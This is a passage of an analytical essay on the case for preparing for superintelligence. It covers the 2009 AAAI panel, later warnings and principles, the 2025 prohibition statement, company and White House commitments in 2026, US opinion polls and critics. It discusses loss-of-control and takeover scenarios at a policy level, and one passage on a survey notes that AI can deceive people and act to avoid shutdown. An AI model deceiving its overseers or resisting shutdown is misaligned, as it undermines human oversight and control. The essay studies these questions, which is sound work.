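The first step is a modest claim, since nobody has shown that superintelligence is impossible or far away. But almost any disaster "may" happen, so the step is a reason to act only when combined with an estimate of how likely the event is and what acting would cost. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century, and a government that had spent heavily to be ready by 2000 would have wasted most of the money.

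Some evidence supports the second step. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace suggests that AI can speed up AI research, though a single doubling would still leave time for laws and treaties. But even a moderate acceleration leaves parliaments and courts further behind, because they work at much the same speed whatever happens in the laboratories, so the step does not depend on an explosion that takes weeks.

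The third step needs the most qualification. Early action may have more effect, but it is harder to tell in advance whether the effect will be good. Influence helps only people who know which way to push, as Vinge admitted when he compared the singularity to an avalanche. In 2000 the people who had thought hardest about the singularity were trying to bring it about as fast as possible, and their leader later decided that success could have destroyed the world. Knowledge also improves with time. Someone drafting AI rules in 2009 would probably not have guessed that the leading systems would learn from vast amounts of text.

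The fourth step is partly true. Polls in 2026 found that most Americans knew about the warnings and wanted AI to slow down. The European Union already required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, but few countries had binding rules written with superintelligence in mind.

### From reassurance in 2009 to alarm in 2014

When AI researchers first considered the question as a profession, they mostly wanted to calm people down. In 2008, Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading researchers, who met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. Molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to discuss the risks of modifying genes, while some of their own experiments were paused under a moratorium. The AI researchers felt no such urgency. Horvitz and Selman (2009),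 in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, noted that people in the field openly called its progress somewhat disappointing.

The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control. It recommended public outreach to explain why such outcomes were unlikely and to draw attention to nearer-term problems. Some members thought that outsiders had created a sense of urgency, and mentioned Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of it. The interim report gives little of the reasoning behind the panel's conclusion, so it is hard to judge how well founded the reassurance was.

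Some of the panel's narrower advice looks better now. The panel wanted more research on how to verify what complex systems will do, and some members wanted a clearer definition of "intelligence explosion". It also warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that learned about its victims. As far as the chairs knew, nobody had yet done so.

A 2012 book reprinted the report as *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012), together with a reply that was also relaxed, but for a different reason. According to the reply, the singularity was unlike climate change, and "no one need cry in the wilderness" about it. More and more people would join in over time, "mostly for happy reasons". Many more people did join in, but many of them were frightened.

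The panel's calm lasted about five years. In the slides *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the researchers had found the outside warnings too alarmist, but he reported that a good fraction of the field had since changed its mind, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. Horvitz (2014) explained in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* that the panel's one-year study had also led to a much longer one, which he meant to continue for a century.

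The best-known warning of that period came from the physicist Stephen Hawking, writing with Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* (May 2014) used *Transcendence*, a film about a mind in a computer, as its starting point. They accepted Good's argument that machines might repeatedly improve their own design. They thought the short-term effects of AI would depend on who controlled it, and the long-term effects on whether anyone could control it.

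They asked readers to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had sent a message saying it would arrive in a few decades. Nobody would simply reply that we would leave the lights on, they wrote, but people were responding to AI in more or less that way. They saw little serious research on the problem outside four small non-profit institutes, one of which Tegmark had just helped to found.

The comparison is a good answer to complacency, but it leaves out that people can choose not to build a superintelligence, whereas they could not stop aliens from arriving. The article asked what we could do to improve our chances and did not suggest refusing to build one. Eleven years later, Russell and Wilczek signed a statement that proposed refusing.

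### Wood's principles and Chace's warning about work

David Wood's cautious definition of a Singularitarian commits nobody to act, but he has written one of the fullest programmes of action. He developed it over years of discussions at London Futurists, whose meetings he has chaired since 2008. Transpolitica's *The question of urgency* gives three reasons for starting at once. Human-level AI might arrive as early as 2030, although Wood does not think this is the most likely date. Even if it is decades away, the world may need decades to adopt good rules, as it has with climate change. The rules would in any case help with other powerful technologies, such as engineered organisms.

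The second reason is the most persuasive because it does not depend on AI arriving soon. If AI is 30 years away and the rules take 25 years to agree on and enforce, work on them has to start within five years.

Wood supports his refusal to name a date with a thought experiment in which everyone agrees that AI lacks seven human abilities, and researchers have a promising idea for supplying one. The idea might fail, supply only that ability, or supply several others as well, and nobody can tell beforehand which will happen. He also lists 16 ways of improving AI and points out that they can be combined in 120 pairs. He says there are more than five thousand combinations of three, but the correct number is 560. A long list of options makes a standstill less likely, though it doesn't show that any of them will be enough.

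Transpolitica's *The Singularity Principles* sets out 21 rules in four groups:

- Before building something, developers should ask whether the goal is desirable, who else it will affect and how badly it might go wrong.
- The product should be resilient, and people should be able to understand it, check it and audit it.
- During development, people should remain accountable and keep oversight of the system.
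- Governments and others should build consensus around the principles, turn them into law, and halt development where developers do not follow them.

Much of this is sound engineering practice, and many AI developers would say they already do it. But taken literally, the rule against opacity would exclude today's leading systems, because nobody can fully explain how a large neural network reaches its answers. Whether the principles are mild or drastic therefore depends on who interprets them and who has the power to order a halt. The list sets out what an enforcement body should enforce but does not create one. Wood recognises that a technical fix will not be enough and that incentives, law and politics must also be part of the answer.

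In *The Economic Singularity* (2016), the writer Calum Chace argued that machines might leave most people unable to earn a living well before anyone built a superintelligence. Society would then need another way to distribute income, and he feared a split between the few who owned the machines and everyone else. He wanted governments and researchers to start planning while most people still had jobs.

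Chace's scenario is easier to prepare for than Wood's, since governments already know how to tax, pay benefits and retrain people. It is also easier to recognise, because employment figures would show mass unemployment long before everyone agreed on its cause. But Chace is warning about a different event, an economic singularity, which machines of ordinary human ability could cause. Welfare policy would not stop a superintelligence from killing people.

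### Which preparations cannot wait

The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse make the most detailed recent case in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers would probably produce a century of technical progress in less than ten years. They estimate that the total amount of thinking done by AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by humans.

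To show what this would be like, they compress the events of 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. People think no faster than before, so it is as if technology had kept its usual pace but everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

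Many people who expect superintelligence think there is only one preparation worth making, which is to solve the alignment problem. If people fail at that, nothing else will help, and if they succeed, the superintelligence can deal with the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some work can wait. There is limited value in searching by hand for new medicines if AI will soon search much faster, and they would leave most work on nanotechnology until later too. But they give several reasons why other preparations cannot wait:

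- **The danger may come before the help.** A small group might use AI of intermediate ability to seize a country. The group would then control the superintelligence that everyone had hoped would restore the balance.
- **Early rules tend to last.** The last major agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and governments may make new ones by about 2027.
- **Some things are slow however good the advice is.** Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty. Politicians and chief executives also stay in office for years, so whoever holds power when the explosion begins may hold it throughout.
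- **Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win.** The United States and China might each promise to share the benefits if they reach superintelligence first. Once one of them has done so, it has no reason to make that promise.

The last reason is that a country with a 20% chance of controlling everything should usually prefer a guaranteed 20% share, because the first part of an enormous fortune is worth far more to it than the last. But the winner would have to keep its promise to share when nobody could force it to. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a promise credible would be very challenging, and hope that AI might help.

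They also propose some ordinary steps. Governments could let civil servants use the best AI models and train them to do so. While companies still need them, machine-learning researchers could agree to refuse work for those that crossed certain lines. Everyone could agree in advance on a trigger point, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, so that people did not put off acting because each advance seemed small.

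A trigger is a good idea, but someone has to measure whether it has been reached. Anthropic's figure of 26% covers the research that Claude leads, which is not the same as the labour it does, so the figure doesn't show that we are halfway to the trigger.

They also suggest that starting the explosion earlier might help slow it, because improving algorithms now would leave less room for sudden improvement later. This might lower its peak speed, but it would also use up years that people could have spent preparing, and to outsiders it would look exactly like a race.

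MacAskill and Moorhouse compare waiting for certainty with trying to buy home insurance when smoke is already coming under the kitchen door. Insurers can set a price because many houses burn down every year, but there is no such record for singularities. The comparison is therefore most convincing for measures that are cheap or useful anyway. Training civil servants would be worthwhile even if AI turned out to be no more important than the Internet. Stopping the AI industry would then be a very expensive mistake, so people who want to stop it need a stronger argument than the insurance comparison.

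### From open letters to a White House accord

By late 2025 much of the debate was about stopping the development of superintelligence. On 22 October the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and whose president is Tegmark, launched its Statement on Superintelligence (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

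The signatories came from well beyond the old Singularitarian circle. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised a one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023, soon counted more than 50,000 signatures.

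The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal global ban, unlike the temporary pause that the same institute had requested in 2023. Both readings are possible because the text does not specify who would decide that scientists agree or that the public has accepted the risk, and if neither condition is ever met, the safety requirement would amount to a ban.

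In July 2026 more than 1,100 people working in the AI industry signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked governments to prepare ways of slowing development, a more modest request than a prohibition. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the Associated Press' *IMF-World Bank Meetings Focus on Global Risks and Potential Benefits of AI* (2026), he proposed that leading companies work out a coordinated way to pause. At the end of the month, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House.

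| Document | What it asks for | What it binds anyone to |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition until scientists agree that it is safe and the public accepts it | Nothing |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Government preparations for slowing AI | Nothing |
| Amodei's essay, September 2026 | Outside evaluators inside companies, coordination on pace, and international cooperation | A promise by Anthropic on evaluators, which OpenAI said it would match |
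| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No legal duty, since the accord is voluntary |
| Clark's lecture, October 2026 | Government preparation before a crisis | Nothing |

The only commitments in the table are promises by the companies, which could withdraw them. An evaluator inside a company may also learn a great deal that it cannot tell the public, as METR's work at Anthropic showed.

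The accord calls for internal and external reviews, according to Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*. It does not require a company to stop if a review goes badly. President Trump opposed stricter regulation because he thought slowing down would help China. In October, Pointer thought Congress was unlikely to pass any of its pending bills soon.

Jack Clark took the argument to economists, bankers and policymakers in an October lecture in Bangkok, "Inside the Event Horizon". *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) explains that he wanted them to expect significant, rapid change. He believed the singularity had begun, and Asianet Newsable reports that he thought there was a "small number of years" left to act. He said governments should prepare for the next phase instead of waiting for an obvious crisis. He also wanted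 infrastructure that could support much more computing. This would help people share in AI's benefits, but more computing power also makes faster AI development possible.

The officials in Bangkok were more interested in guardrails and jobs than in a singularity. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, compared AI to a racing car that needs barriers to protect the spectators. Clark replied that it was more like racing at night, perhaps without brakes, and said that his children's toys faced more regulation than the systems he worked on. Georgieva expected AI to be good for employment overall, but thought that young people who would once have had professional careers might end up serving coffee. Tiff Macklem, governor of the Bank of Canada, recalled that trade had also made countries richer while destroying millions of people's livelihoods, and warned of a backlash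 unless governments helped those who lost out. This is close to Chace's concern, and finance ministries can act on it without first deciding whether a superintelligence is possible.

### What Americans know and want

The Statement makes public support a condition. The most relevant survey is one the Future of Life Institute commissioned itself. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the results from 2,000 American adults, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks. About 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% thought developers should first confirm that they could control it and make it safe.

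Later polls asked about AI in general. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) report three national polls from a two-week period in September 2026.

| Poll | Adults | Dates | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute | 2,000 | 29 September to 5 October 2025 | 64% would forbid superhuman AI or wait until it is safe |
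| CBS News | 2,051 | 16 to 18 September 2026 | Most would slow AI down but not stop it |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 | Four days to 20 September 2026 | 55% say slowing down would be good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC | 2,140 | 24 to 28 September 2026 | 64% say AI is developing too fast, 8% too slowly |

The polls agree fairly well, although the two figures of 64% come from different questions. In the AP-NORC poll, majorities of both parties said AI was developing too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But only about a fifth preferred each party for the job, and 39% trusted neither.

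Opinion seems to have hardened. In 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked Americans about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. According to AI Impacts' summary, 31% supported developing them, 27% were opposed, and the median respondent gave them a 54% chance of arriving by 2028. Many people still expect advanced AI soon. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 49% expected superhuman AI within five years. The 2018 and 2025 questions describe different machines, so the comparison is only rough. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected.

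The institute's survey may not measure opinion reliably. Its description included the claim that many researchers thought AI might go from expert to superhuman ability within months or even weeks, which may have frightened some respondents. Some also apparently agreed with whatever sounded reasonable, because proposals that seem to conflict were both popular. The three most popular approaches were slow and heavily regulated development, regulation like that of medicines, and regulation like that of software, which governments regulate far less than medicines. Among people who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, although heavy regulation was that group's most popular choice.

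Tegmark claimed more than his own survey showed when he said that 95% of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence. He evidently subtracted the 5% who wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. The survey classed 16% as accepting superhuman AI under current conditions and another 16% as ambiguous, so opposition was large but far from unanimous.

The survey also asked 16 questions to test what people knew about AI's existing abilities. About 24% of people scored high, 61% moderate and 15% low. The high scorers were more worried, and 79% of them called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of the low scorers. The test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and take steps to avoid being shut down, so a high score partly measured knowledge of alarming facts. That makes the result weaker evidence than it looks against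 the AAAI panel's hope that people who understood AI better would relax. People who described their own knowledge as advanced were more open to letting companies go ahead.

None of these results shows that people understand an intelligence explosion. Few respondents in the institute's survey thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, even after reading that many researchers expected it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news about calls for a slowdown. That is a high share for such a subject, but people can follow the news without knowing what to do if the warnings are right. The polls also covered only the United States.

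### Preparing for the wrong thing

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), computer scientists at Princeton, think the case starts from a mistaken picture of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* they compare it with electricity and the Internet, which changed the world over decades. After researchers invent a method, companies have to build products with it, and people have to reorganise their work around those products. Factories took about 40 years to get large gains from electric motors, because they first had to rearrange their buildings and production.

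They want governments to build *resilience*, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it, whatever its cause. Better computer security, screening of orders for dangerous biological material, reporting of AI accidents and protection for whistleblowers would help. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies, because that would be hard to enforce, concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies.

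Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is strong where it overlaps with MacAskill and Moorhouse's cheaper proposals, since both sides can support better security and better-informed officials. It is weaker if the second step of the case is true. Resilience depends on people noticing a harm, finding its cause and responding before the next one. An intelligence explosion inside a few laboratories would not have to wait for factories or offices to reorganise, and a superintelligence might anticipate the response. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a machine would gain that power, so the disagreement depends on facts about AI that policy cannot settle.

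In *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the real danger was a different loss of control, in which people would hand authority to machines that did not understand what they were doing. This can happen without a superintelligence if doctors, judges or soldiers stop checking the machines' answers and gradually lose the ability to do so.

Jaron Lanier (2023), in *There Is No A.I.*, objects to treating AI as a creature. He prefers to see it as a way for people to combine their work, because an AI system learns from things that people wrote, drew and recorded. He argues that if we think of it as a mind with its own destiny, we forget those people and stop feeling responsible for how we use it. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who feared losing his job to self-driving trucks, was an example of what pollsters had found. He mentioned *The Terminator*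 and said there was nothing he could do to control AI. That feeling may have come from films, economic reality or both.

Dennett and Lanier are right that talk of an unstoppable singularity can make people passive. Yudkowsky even treated calm acceptance as progress in his scale of future shock. But according to most warnings since 2025, people can still stop it, and anyone who asks a government to forbid something is hardly giving up responsibility. Some measures, such as keeping people able to check and reverse decisions, would also be needed against both a careless handover to weak machines and a takeover by strong ones.

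There is better evidence on whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. Some participants read headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, while others read about present problems such as bias and disinformation. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about the present problems, which remained their greater concern. This is reassuring about readers, but it doesn't show that lawmakers, who have limited time, can attend to both equally well.

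A more cynical objection is that AI companies benefit commercially from alarm. Calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and strict licensing could keep out smaller competitors. The AI researcher Andrew Ng accused some large companies in 2023 of spreading fear of extinction for that reason. The charge does not fit the Statement, which would forbid what several companies are trying to build. It also does not easily explain OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Pointer reports that the company also postponed its plans to sell shares that year.

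It is harder to dismiss in Anthropic's case. The company warns investors that it could lose to rivals if it does not let AI build better AI, while its leaders ask the world to help them slow down. Both may be sincere, because the leaders can fear the race and also fear losing it. Clark acknowledges the conflict, describing himself as both a narrator of what is happening in AI and one of the people causing it. His audience in Bangkok had to decide how far to believe him, though he has a large stake in being believed and they could not check most of what he knows about Anthropic's unreleased systems.
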